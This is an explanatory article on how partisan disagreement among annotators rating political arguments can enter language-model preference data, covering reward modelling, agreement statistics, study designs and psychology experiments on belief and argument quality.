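# Partisan differences in rating political arguments and their effect on language-model preference data

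## How annotators' judgements become a training signal

Developers use people's judgements to teach a language model which of its possible answers is better. These people, called annotators, read two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. When the answers are political arguments, annotators tend to favour the ones that support their own side, and in the United States Democrats and Republicans often disagree about which of two arguments is better. This disagreement can then enter the data the model learns from.

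Suppose a developer asks a model for a short argument about whether the United States should tighten its gun laws, and the model writes two. The first is for stricter laws, on the ground that a waiting period keeps guns away from people in a passing crisis. The second is against them, on the ground that criminals ignore such rules and only lawful owners bear the burden. Both are equally long and fluent. A Democratic annotator picks the first, while a Republican annotator who sees the same screen and instructions picks the second.

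### From a choice to a trained model

Each choice becomes a preference pair consisting of the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Annotation forms often let people mark how much better a response is, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. A Democratic annotator's reasons are lost at this point, and so is her party affiliation unless someone has decided to keep it.

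A reward model then learns from thousands of such pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra part that outputs a single number for each response, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict what annotators prefer. The standard bridge between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model. In words, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. In symbols, with r_A and r_B for the two scores:

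P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. For each pair, training adjusts the scores to reduce −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. Training on the Democrat's pair therefore raises the score of the argument for stricter laws relative to its rival's, and training on the Republican's pair lowers it.

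The formula gives each response one score and has no term for who is judging. It treats annotators' choices as noisy measurements of the response's own strength. A probability of 50% could come from a panel whose members all choose at random, or from an evenly split panel where every Democrat picks one argument and every Republican picks the other. If the second panel had more members from one party, that party's preferred argument would get the higher score.

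Reward models also handle real disagreement poorly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's answer, and found that annotators clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The reward models they trained favoured one response on those pairs about as decisively as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not fix this. The prompts were general requests to chatbots and the study did not sort annotators by party, so it tests how reward models handle disagreement in general, not partisan disagreement specifically.

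In the last stage of training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preference pairs, usually through the same Bradley–Terry formula.

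OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic documented case. As described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, compare outputs and carry out the main evaluations. For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison, so nine responses yielded 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, on prompts that only occasionally touched on controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this process captures the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

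They also tested whether those preferences carry over to people outside the training group. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The drop was small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening, and splitting them by party could give quite different results.

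Annotators then evaluate the finished model. InstructGPT's contractors preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and a second team that had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at a similar rate. Using a second team guards against a model that has merely learned the first team's habits, but it offers little protection if both teams lean the same way. A model that had learned to argue more readily for stricter gun laws would win more comparisons before a mostly Democratic panel, and the extra wins would be taken as evidence of higher quality.

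Human annotators no longer supply all of this signal, because developers also use AI judges, language models that rate or compare text in a human annotator's place. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that AI preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, while leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of each they use. Outsiders also can't easily check who the annotators are, because no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

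### What "the better argument" can mean

The two annotators in the gun example may have been answering different questions. Research on argument quality distinguishes logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions in common use. Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade a target audience through clear style, fitting tone, good order, credibility and emotional appeal. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, depends on whether the argument helps to settle the wider debate in terms its audience can accept and answers the objections that matter.

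The argument for a waiting period could do well on one of these and badly on another. It might follow from its premises but persuade nobody, or persuade many readers while ignoring the objection that someone in danger may need a gun immediately.

*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate forum post that pretends to defend government censorship and is probably ironic. Three annotators with advanced degrees in linguistics rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotator who rated its effectiveness 1 rated its cogency 4 and its overall quality 2. If the form had asked only for overall quality, the data would have contained only the 2 from that annotator.

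An instruction to "pick the better argument" also requires annotators to combine several qualities into one judgement, without specifying how to weigh them. Researchers do not agree on the weights either. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 83 papers for *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* and found work that defines a good argument by its persuasiveness, its help in reaching agreement, its contribution to deliberation, or people's preference for it.

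The wording of a question can change annotators' answers even when the item they are judging stays the same. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned them. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features. InstructGPT's contractors also worked to different priorities at different stages, putting helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models.

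The choice of sense also determines whether letting political agreement affect a rating counts as a mistake. If annotators are asked which argument persuades them, a Republican who is unmoved by the case for stricter gun laws answers correctly by not choosing it. If they are asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises, his view of the conclusion should be irrelevant. Politics can still affect ratings in the logical sense, because annotators must also judge whether the premises are worth believing, and people who disagree about guns often disagree about the facts.

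### Three sources of disagreement

Data buyers have traditionally attributed annotators' errors to carelessness. A tired or hurried annotator clicks at random or always picks the response on the left. Random clicking adds noise but would not explain errors that correlate with party. Researchers can look for carelessness without knowing annotators' opinions. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 600 British crowdworkers whether arguments were political, and replaced two who gave unvarying answers at an unusual speed. Fleisig and colleagues list other checks, such as control items on which no reasonable person could disagree.

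Screening out annotators who disagree with the majority is riskier. On a panel of eight Democrats and two Republicans, the Republicans will look unreliable on gun control however carefully they read. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this mistake comes from confusing two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose label is far from the panel's average is biased in the statistical sense, but she is not necessarily prejudiced or wrong, since the average itself may be skewed. Romberg and colleagues found three argument-quality datasets whose creators had excluded annotators for disagreeing with their peers.

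Careful annotators also apply different standards. One rewards statistics, another a vivid example, and a third brevity. In the chatbot data that Zhang and colleagues examined, differences of this sort were far more common than mistakes. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, were a factor in 14% and 24%. None of the ten categories in the study covers agreement with a political conclusion, but they were not designed to describe political arguments, so we can infer little about such arguments from its absence.

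The remaining source is agreement with the conclusion. An argument is congenial when the annotator, or the annotator's party, already favours its conclusion. The congeniality effect is the rise in a rating that comes from this alone, with quality held fixed. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on the audience's personality and one on its political and religious ideology. Both indicate that these traits often influence whether an argument persuades more than its language does. Because the studies concern persuasion, they most directly support a congeniality effect on ratings of rhetorical quality.

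Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators' partisanship should affect their choice between two arguments when the conclusions differ, but not when they are the same. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two arguments about gun laws are equally good and that a congenial conclusion adds one point to the score an annotator has in mind. If one argument favours stricter laws and the other opposes them, a Democrat prefers the first 73% of the time and a Republican 27%. If both favour stricter laws, the extra point goes to both or to neither, so it cancels in the subtraction and each annotator chooses either argument 50% of the time. Pairwise choices have a good reputation because people compare more reliably than they score on an absolute scale, as Robinson and colleagues note, but when the conclusions are opposed, annotators are also, in effect, choosing a side.

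A single choice doesn't show why an annotator made it. The Republican who rejected the waiting-period argument may have skimmed it, disliked its reliance on a hypothetical crisis, or disagreed with its conclusion. Reversing the conclusion while keeping the form would help distinguish these reasons. An annotator who dislikes hypothetical cases should also mark down an argument against gun control that relies on one, whereas an annotator who objected to the original conclusion should now approve. Partisan divergence, a systematic difference between Democratic and Republican annotators over the same items, is only visible across many items and people. It can also have mixed causes, since members of the two parties might differ in their standards as well as their conclusions.

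### Party and ideology

Partisan differences in ratings can't be detected unless dataset creators record annotators' politics, and few do. Of the 103 argument-quality datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, three included information on annotators' political views, and 45 included no annotator attributes.

American pollsters usually record party by first asking people whether they consider themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents. "Independent" is the most common answer, chosen by 43% in the polling company Gallup's 2024 interviews, against 28% for each party. Many pollsters then ask independents which party they lean towards. In Gallup's 2025 results from 13,454 interviews, as reported by the television station KGUN 9, 27% identified with each party, 20% were independents who leaned Democratic, 15% were independents who leaned Republican, and 10% were independents who leaned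 to neither.

The sample therefore depends heavily on how a researcher treats leaners, the independents who lean toward a party. Counting them as partisans yields groups of 47% and 42%. Dropping all independents excludes nearly half of the public and leaves only people who claim a party outright, who may well react more strongly to an argument they agree with. Two studies could both report a "Democratic" rating but have surveyed rather different people.

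Ideology (whether people call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative) is a separate question from party. In Gallup's 2025 data, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal; 32% of Democrats were moderates and 8% were conservatives. Among independents, 47% were moderates and the rest were split between liberals and conservatives. A study that compares liberals with conservatives leaves out about a third of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans, and includes about half of independents. If liberals and conservatives judge arguments more by their conclusions than moderates do, the gap will be wider in such a study than in one that compares the two parties.

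A political label doesn't determine a person's view on a given issue. For a Democrat who opposes a waiting period for gun purchases, an argument against stricter gun laws would fit her own view but not her party's. A study that records only her party will count her preference for that argument as a preference against her own side.

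## How partisan divergence in argument ratings is measured

To measure partisan divergence, a researcher needs to know who gave each rating, that person's party, and which side the argument takes. Several statistics can compare the parties, and they can produce very different results from the same ratings. All of them measure people's judgements before any model learns from them. Most of the studies below applied these statistics to offensive comments, chatbot safety or political stance, so their figures illustrate the methods better than they describe argument ratings.

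### Four arguments and two parties

Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate four arguments about gun laws on a scale from 1 to 6. Two arguments favour stricter laws (left) and two oppose them (right), and each side has a strong argument and a weak one. The average ratings, which are invented, look like this:

| Argument | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, left | 4.6 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
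| Weak, left | 3.9 | 2.7 | +1.2 |
| Strong, right | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| Weak, right | 2.7 | 3.9 | −1.2 |

The parties differ by 1.2 points on every argument. Each party gives the higher rating on half of the arguments, so the differences cancel and both parties have an overall average of 3.65. Reporting only the gap between the overall averages, which is 0, would wrongly suggest that party makes no difference.

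Members of both parties can tell strong arguments from weak ones, rating the strong argument 0.7 points higher whichever side it supports. But they also rate arguments for their own side 1.2 points higher than arguments for the other side, a difference called the congeniality effect. As a result, they rate their own side's weak argument (3.9) above the other side's strong one (3.4).

The interaction between the annotator's party and the argument's side measures this pattern. It is the change in the gap between the parties' ratings when the argument switches sides. Here the gap goes from +1.2 to −1.2, a change of 2.4 points. Half of that change, 1.2 points, is the congeniality effect averaged over the two parties.

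The interaction stays the same if one party rates all arguments more harshly or if one side's arguments are better. If Republicans gave every argument half a point less, the gap between the parties' average ratings would become 0.5, but the interaction would still be 2.4. If the left-wing arguments were better by 0.4 points and everyone rated them accordingly, Democrats would favour the left-wing arguments by 1.6 points and Republicans would favour the right-wing ones by 0.8. These preferences would still average 1.2 points, so the interaction would still be 2.4.

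However, the interaction in those ratings doesn't show which party is more partisan unless a researcher has an independent reason to think the two sides' arguments are equally good. A researcher who saw only the ratings might think Democrats were twice as partisan as Republicans.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the labels of two annotators, or the majority labels of two groups, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

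kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing ratings, and scales on which a 5 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. But it treats all annotators as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa allows for one side of the comparison tending to rate higher than the other. For this reason, *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) builds on kappa to compare two pools of annotators. Its measure, "cross-kappa", compares each rating only with ratings from the other pool.

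A single alpha for a whole panel can hide a partisan split. On a large, evenly divided panel where everyone picks their own side's argument from pairs shown in random order, two randomly chosen annotators agree about half the time. This is the rate expected by chance, so alpha is about 0, as it would be if everyone clicked at random. Calculating kappa separately within and across parties distinguishes the two cases. On the partisan panel, kappa is 1 within each party and −1 across parties, while on a panel that clicks at random it is near 0 for both.

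Those figures apply when the data record whether an annotator chose the first or the second argument on the screen. If the same choices are recorded as "left-wing" or "right-wing" instead, a Democrat and a Republican never use the same label, so observed and chance agreement are both 0 and the cross-party kappa rises from −1 to 0.

Chance correction can also produce low scores despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two annotators each call 95% of arguments acceptable and agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05.

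Low agreement among raters of the same party also lowers agreement between the parties. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected ten judgements on each of 30,497 arguments. Annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The average kappa was only 0.12 for these judgements but 0.83 for which side an argument took, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the low figure.

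Wong and colleagues divide the cross-party kappa by the square root of the product of the two pools' own reliabilities, because a low cross-party kappa can reflect low agreement within each party as well as division between them. If Democrats and Republicans each agreed among themselves at 0.12, for example, a cross-party kappa of 0.10 would be close to the highest one could expect, and the adjusted value would be 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that the pools differ no more than repeated samples from a single pool. Wong and colleagues also reject the common rule that kappa or alpha should exceed 0.6, since agreement on subjective tasks is usually well below that.

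Kendall's W is the usual statistic for rankings. It adds up each argument's ranks and measures how far the totals spread, from 0 (no overall order) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). If all annotators rank the four arguments as their party's averages do, W is 1 within each party and 0.2 for a panel split evenly between the parties. Because W is never negative, a low value could mean either that two groups have opposed rankings or that the panel shares a weak common order with a lot of noise. As with alpha, the remedy is to calculate W separately for each party.

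### Party averages and random halves

Another approach is to average each party's ratings of every argument and correlate the two sets of averages. In the four-argument example the correlation is about −0.49. For a balanced set like this one, with q for the quality effect and c for the congeniality effect, it equals:

(q² − c²) / (q² + c²)

The correlation therefore depends on how much the arguments differ in quality as well as on partisanship. If the strong arguments scored 2.4 points higher than the weak ones instead of 0.7, the correlation would be +0.60, although the congeniality effect would still be 1.2. Adding a few very weak arguments to a dataset can make the parties appear to agree. The correlation also doesn't measure differences in harshness, since it stays the same if one party rates every argument a point lower.

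Real annotators' average ratings contain noise, so the averages of two groups with identical views would correlate at less than 1. The natural benchmark is the correlation between random halves of the panel. Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten judgements into two random sets of five, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.42. If the scores from five Democrats and five Republicans per argument also correlated at 0.42, there would be no sign of partisan divergence. A correlation of 0.10 would be a sign of divergence if random splits rarely produced one that low.

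The random groups must be the same size as the party groups. By the Spearman–Brown formula, going from five annotators in each half to twenty would raise a correlation of 0.42 to about 0.74. With twenty annotators in each group, a cross-party correlation of 0.42 would point to a real difference.

### Cohesion within and across groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas into one framework. In-group cohesion is how much members of a group agree with one another, and cross-group cohesion is how much they agree with everyone outside it. The framework accepts several measures of agreement. The Group Association Index divides in-group cohesion, measured with alpha, by cross-group cohesion, measured with cross-kappa. A value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. If both kinds of cohesion are low and the index is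 near 1, annotators find the task hard regardless of group.

To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers use a permutation test. They shuffle the group labels among annotators, keep each person's ratings intact, and recalculate the result. After many shuffles, they count how often the random groups give a value at least as extreme as the real one. Unlike simpler tests, this method accounts for many ratings coming from the same person.

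The index can mislead when groups strongly disagree, which matters for political arguments. If every annotator in the four-argument example gave exactly their party's average rating, in-group cohesion would be 1 and cross-group cohesion −0.49, making the index about −2. By the usual rule, a value below 1 means that annotators agree more with outsiders than with their own group, but here the opposite is true. Interpreting the index for strongly opposed groups therefore requires looking at its two components as well.

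Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied GRASP to Democrats, Republicans and Independents. For Democrats, "outsiders" were Republicans and Independents together, so the index did not directly compare the two parties. It was also sensitive to which annotators were included. In a set of toxicity ratings, the researchers removed 17 annotators who had low agreement with the rest, 12 of them Republicans. The Republicans' index rose from 0.78 to 1.12, which reversed its meaning.

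### Models with terms for annotators and arguments

A mixed model estimates the interaction directly while allowing for differences between people and between arguments:

rating = baseline + a × party + b × side + c × (party × side) + annotator term + item term + error

The annotator term accounts for how harshly or generously each person rates in general, and the item term accounts for whatever makes everyone rate a particular argument higher or lower. The coefficient c is the interaction. Its size depends on how the researcher codes the groups, so two studies can report very different coefficients for the same congeniality effect. In the four-argument example, c is 2.4 if Democrats and left-wing arguments are coded as +½ and Republicans and right-wing arguments as −½, but 0.6 if the codes are +1 and −1.

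The model should also let the congeniality effect vary between annotators. Otherwise, forty ratings by one strongly partisan annotator count as forty independent pieces of evidence about her party.

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, used a model of this family that treats labels as ordered without assuming equal steps between them. Their 398 annotators judged whether statements from news articles presented global warming as a serious concern. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to say that a statement did. Like the average gap in the four-argument example, that figure averages the effect of party over all the statements. It would not show whether Republicans read some statements as more alarmed than other annotators did and some as less alarmed.

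### Choosing between two arguments

On a rating scale, each annotator has to decide what a 4 means. Asking annotators to choose between two arguments avoids this problem, but what can be learned from their choices depends on which arguments the researcher pairs.

The congeniality effect cancels when two arguments on the same side are compared, so in the four-argument example the parties would agree on the two same-side pairs and disagree on the four pairs with one argument from each side. Gretz and colleagues paired arguments only within the same topic and side to avoid annotator bias, so their pairs can't be used to test whether people favour their own side.

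A single choice also doesn't show how much better the rater thought one argument was. A Democrat who picks the weak left-wing argument over the strong right-wing one (3.9 against 3.4) leaves the same record as one who picks the strong left-wing argument over the weak right-wing one (4.6 against 2.7). The size of the difference can be estimated from many choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one rating point equals one point of score, Democrats would make the first choice 62% of the time and the second 87%. But even many choices can't show whether they thought both arguments were good or both were bad.

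Comparing arguments in pairs is also expensive. Robinson and colleagues ranked 100 British political arguments from left to right, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, and paid for judgements on 934. They report an alpha of 0.889 for this task and only 0.305 when annotators judged arguments one at a time. This contrast overstates the advantage of pairs. Annotators who judged single arguments were asked a different question, whether an argument was political at all, and the higher figure compares two rankings that each pooled many people's choices. On individual pairs, all three annotators gave the same answer only 28% of the time when asked which argument was more left-wing, and 22.5% when asked which was more right-wing.

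### Predicting the other side's ratings

In vicarious annotation, people predict how members of another group would judge an item. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for comments on American news videos. Democrats, Republicans and Independents rated how offensive they found each comment, then predicted how offensive people of the other affiliations would find it. Comparing these predictions with the other groups' own ratings shows how well each group understands what offends the others.

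Applied to arguments, the method could show whether a Democrat who gives a right-wing argument a 2 recognises that Republicans would find it strong. The rating alone wouldn't show this.

People can agree in their predictions of another group's ratings and still be wrong. On comments about abortion, Republicans' and Independents' predictions of what Democrats would find offensive agreed at a kappa of 0.57, but neither group predicted Democrats' actual ratings better than chance. A developer who used such predictions in place of missing Democrats' ratings would get consistent but wrong labels.

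Adding more annotators only partly helps. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat the task as estimating a group's average judgement. For k annotators, the expected squared error is:

bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Here V is how much individual predictions vary and ρ is how strongly their errors correlate. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so adding more people does not remove shared misconceptions. The study's annotators predicted whether men, women and non-binary people would find comments toxic. They were less accurate about other genders than about their own, and the gains from adding annotators soon levelled off.

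Partisans probably share misconceptions of this kind. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans on average overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question. If people similarly exaggerate how differently the other side rates arguments, the gap between their own ratings and the ratings they predict for the other side will overstate the real divergence.

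### Design errors

The most common problem is too few annotators per party. If ratings of one argument vary within each party with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, then with three annotators per party the standard error of the gap between the parties is about 1.0, almost as large as the gap of 1.2 in the four-argument example. With fifty per party, it is 0.24. Adding arguments reduces some of the noise, but the same three Democrats would still represent all Democrats.

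Open recruitment can produce partisan groups of unequal size. Weerasooriya and colleagues' pilot pool was 66% Democratic, 23% Republican and 11% Independent, so they required at least six annotators from each group in every batch of the main study. Pandita and colleagues describe the number of annotators needed per group as an open question.

Party also correlates with age, education and gender. Most of the Democrats in Weerasooriya's pool were women, for instance, so gender could explain part of any difference between Democrats and others. In the global-warming study, the effect of being a Democrat weakened when Luo and colleagues added other characteristics to their model. A permutation test can't rule out these explanations, because it shows only that a difference between groups is unlikely to be chance.

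Researchers can include the other characteristics in the model, as *P1SCO* (2026) does for judgements of social interactions, with terms for ideology, age, gender, nationality and personality. To keep these characteristics from biasing an estimate of the congeniality effect, the model needs the interaction of each one with the argument's side. A term for education alone would capture only whether graduates give higher ratings overall. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether hiring more Republicans would change the labels needs the unadjusted difference, because the labels would also reflect those Republicans' ages and education.

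Each topic needs arguments for both sides, because an unbalanced selection can by itself create a gap between the parties' average ratings. If three quarters of the arguments in the invented example were left-wing, Democrats would average 3.95 and Republicans 3.35, and Democrats would appear to be more generous raters. If all the left-wing arguments were about climate and all the right-wing ones about guns, nobody could separate the effect of side from the effect of topic.

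Researchers can mistake low agreement for partisanship. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) distinguishes disagreement that better design can reduce, such as confusion over vague categories or poor instructions, from disagreement that follows annotators' identities, and notes that one item can provoke both. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' data, the kappa between Democrats and Republicans on comments about guns was −0.01, but Independents also agreed with neither party (−0.04 and −0.03), so the comments may have divided annotators regardless of party. On abortion, Independents agreed with Republicans at 0.36 while Democrats agreed with neither group, which looks much more like a political division. Kappas within each party would help show whether the disagreement about guns was partisan.

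## Controlled experiments on belief, party and the rating of arguments

In most collections of labelled text, an argument's side, topic and quality vary together, so a gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings can have several causes. Experimenters can separate these causes by writing strong and weak arguments for both sides, assigning them to people at random, and measuring how much each factor changes the ratings. The experiments below concern only how people judge arguments and did not include training a model on the results.

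### Belief compared with quality

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) reports three experiments using a task that psychologists at University College London designed to compare how belief and argument quality influence people's ratings of arguments. Participants first rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. The good arguments summarised material from an educational website that covers both sides of each issue. In the first two experiments, the bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

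Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that the researchers checked these materials by having a separate group of 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, compare the good and bad versions side by side. This check can confirm that Democrats see the intended difference in quality, but it leaves more doubt about whether Republicans do.

In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but Hedrih reports that in the published work, whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of about 2.5 for an earlier version.

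Asking people for their beliefs first might suggest to them that those beliefs should affect their ratings. In the second experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann therefore had half of the participants rate the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, and the results held in a sample with considerably less education than the first.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The bad arguments either relied on an authority figure's endorsement or contained evidence both for and against their own conclusion. Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and authority-based ones lowest.

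Two smaller experiments used the same task. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues analysed ratings from 152 Americans. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, analysed ratings from 112. Participants read 75-word arguments and rated quality from 1 to 6 and belief from 1 to 7.

| Difference in quality rating | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
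|---|---|---|
| Good argument over inconsistent one | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Good argument over authority-based one | 1.45 | not tested |
| One step on the belief scale | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| Full belief scale (six steps) | 1.95 | 1.2 |

The 2025 paper gives the value of one step as 0.20 in one place and 0.29 in another. Only 0.20 produces the reported total of 1.2, and 0.29 falls outside the reported confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.25.

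The claim that belief outweighs quality is based on comparing people at opposite ends of the belief scale. For people with milder views, quality matters more. In the 2025 experiment, two participants one step either side of neutral would differ by 0.4 points on the same argument, less than the 0.68-point gap between good and inconsistent arguments. Participants two steps either side would differ by 0.8 points. The invented gun-law ratings used earlier to explain the statistics have a quality gap of 0.7 and a congeniality effect of 1.2, so they resemble the ratings of an annotator with extreme views more than those of a typical one.

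We can use the same slope to estimate roughly how differently the two parties will rate an argument. If Democrats' average belief in a claim is three steps above Republicans', we would expect Democrats to rate an argument for it about 0.6 points higher. If the parties' average beliefs hardly differ, we would expect a gap close to zero, however strongly individuals feel about the claim.

Neither experiment found that belief had a different effect on good arguments than on bad ones. Agreement and quality seemed to add separately to a participant's rating. If so, based on the 2025 figures, someone at the end of the scale would rate an inconsistent argument for their own side about 0.5 points above a good argument for the other side. Based on the 2024 figures, the gap would be almost 1.2 points.

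All these comparisons depend on how bad the bad arguments are. The quality effect would have been much larger if the bad arguments had been gibberish, and smaller if both arguments had been competent. Two answers from the same language model are often similar in fluency and structure, so belief might matter more for preference pairs than it did here. These experiments did not test that.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested one explanation of why belief affects argument ratings. Reading an argument that fits their beliefs might bring supporting facts to people's minds, and they might then credit the argument with evidence it never contained. If so, they should later be more likely to report remembering statements that fit their beliefs, including ones they had never read. After the ratings, participants took a surprise memory test. Belief had no consistent effect on memory for good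 arguments. For inconsistent arguments, memory ratings differed by only 0.24 points on a six-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of belief. Belief affected quality ratings for both kinds of argument, so false memories of this sort can't be the general explanation.

### The same sentences for opposite conclusions

People may give higher ratings to arguments for their own views because those arguments are better. Supporters of gun control may have been persuaded by good arguments for it, and an experimenter may unknowingly write better arguments for one side. The inconsistent arguments in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment help to rule out this explanation.

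Each inconsistent argument presented evidence for its conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it. One example from the 2024 experiment starts with the claim that abortion is safe and a list of problems later faced by women who were denied one. It continues with the counterclaims that abortion makes human life seem disposable and has led people to end pregnancies because of a disability or the sex of the foetus. It ends with an appeal to women's bodily autonomy and the conclusion that abortion should remain legal.

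In the third experiment, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions on each topic contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with a different conclusion. Hedrih reports that participants on each side still gave the higher rating to the version that matched their own politics. Both versions offered nearly the same evidence, so one side's better evidence can't explain the result. The experiment comes closer than anything else in this literature to measuring the congeniality effect with argument quality held fixed.

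The inference still has two gaps. First, the new order might make one version read better, although that alone would lead both groups to prefer the same version. Second, the researchers measured people's beliefs without changing them, so some other difference between left-leaning and right-leaning participants could explain the result. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step is to manipulate beliefs directly.

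The high ratings for inconsistent arguments surprised the researchers, because an authority-based argument is much easier to follow. They suspect that participants overlooked contradictions when the individual statements were strong. Every reader can also find something to agree with in a text that has strong statements on both sides.

People outside the United States also disagree about the strength of identical arguments. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 840 British adults. People favourable to immigrants rated pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the same for anti-immigrant arguments.

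The size of the gap varies with the issue. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* reports how liberals and conservatives rated the arguments behind two US Supreme Court decisions. For Dobbs, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, 57% of conservatives but only 12% of liberals rated the argument very or extremely strong. For Loper, which concerned the less familiar question of how far courts should defer to government agencies, 39% of conservatives and 27% of liberals did. Both rulings pleased conservatives more, so a general tendency among conservatives to rate the Court's arguments highly could explain part of each gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap was 45 percentage points for Dobbs and 12 for Loper.

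### Liberals and conservatives judging logic

In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested whether political beliefs lead people into demonstrable errors. They gave participants syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The form of a syllogism determines whether its conclusion follows, so a judgment of its validity is either right or wrong, whereas everyday arguments have no agreed correct rating and a person can defend almost any score.

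In one of them, the premises are that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug. The conclusion that marijuana should be illegal follows, even for someone who thinks marijuana is harmless. Participants were told to assume that every premise was true and to use no other information.

The first study included 924 visitors to a psychology website, each of whom judged 16 such arguments. Half were valid, and half had conclusions that liberals tend to favour. Participants got 73% right on average. The more conservative they were, the more often they accepted arguments with conservative conclusions and rejected arguments with liberal ones, whether or not the logic was sound. Liberals and conservatives were each better than the other group at catching flawed arguments for the opposing side's conclusions.

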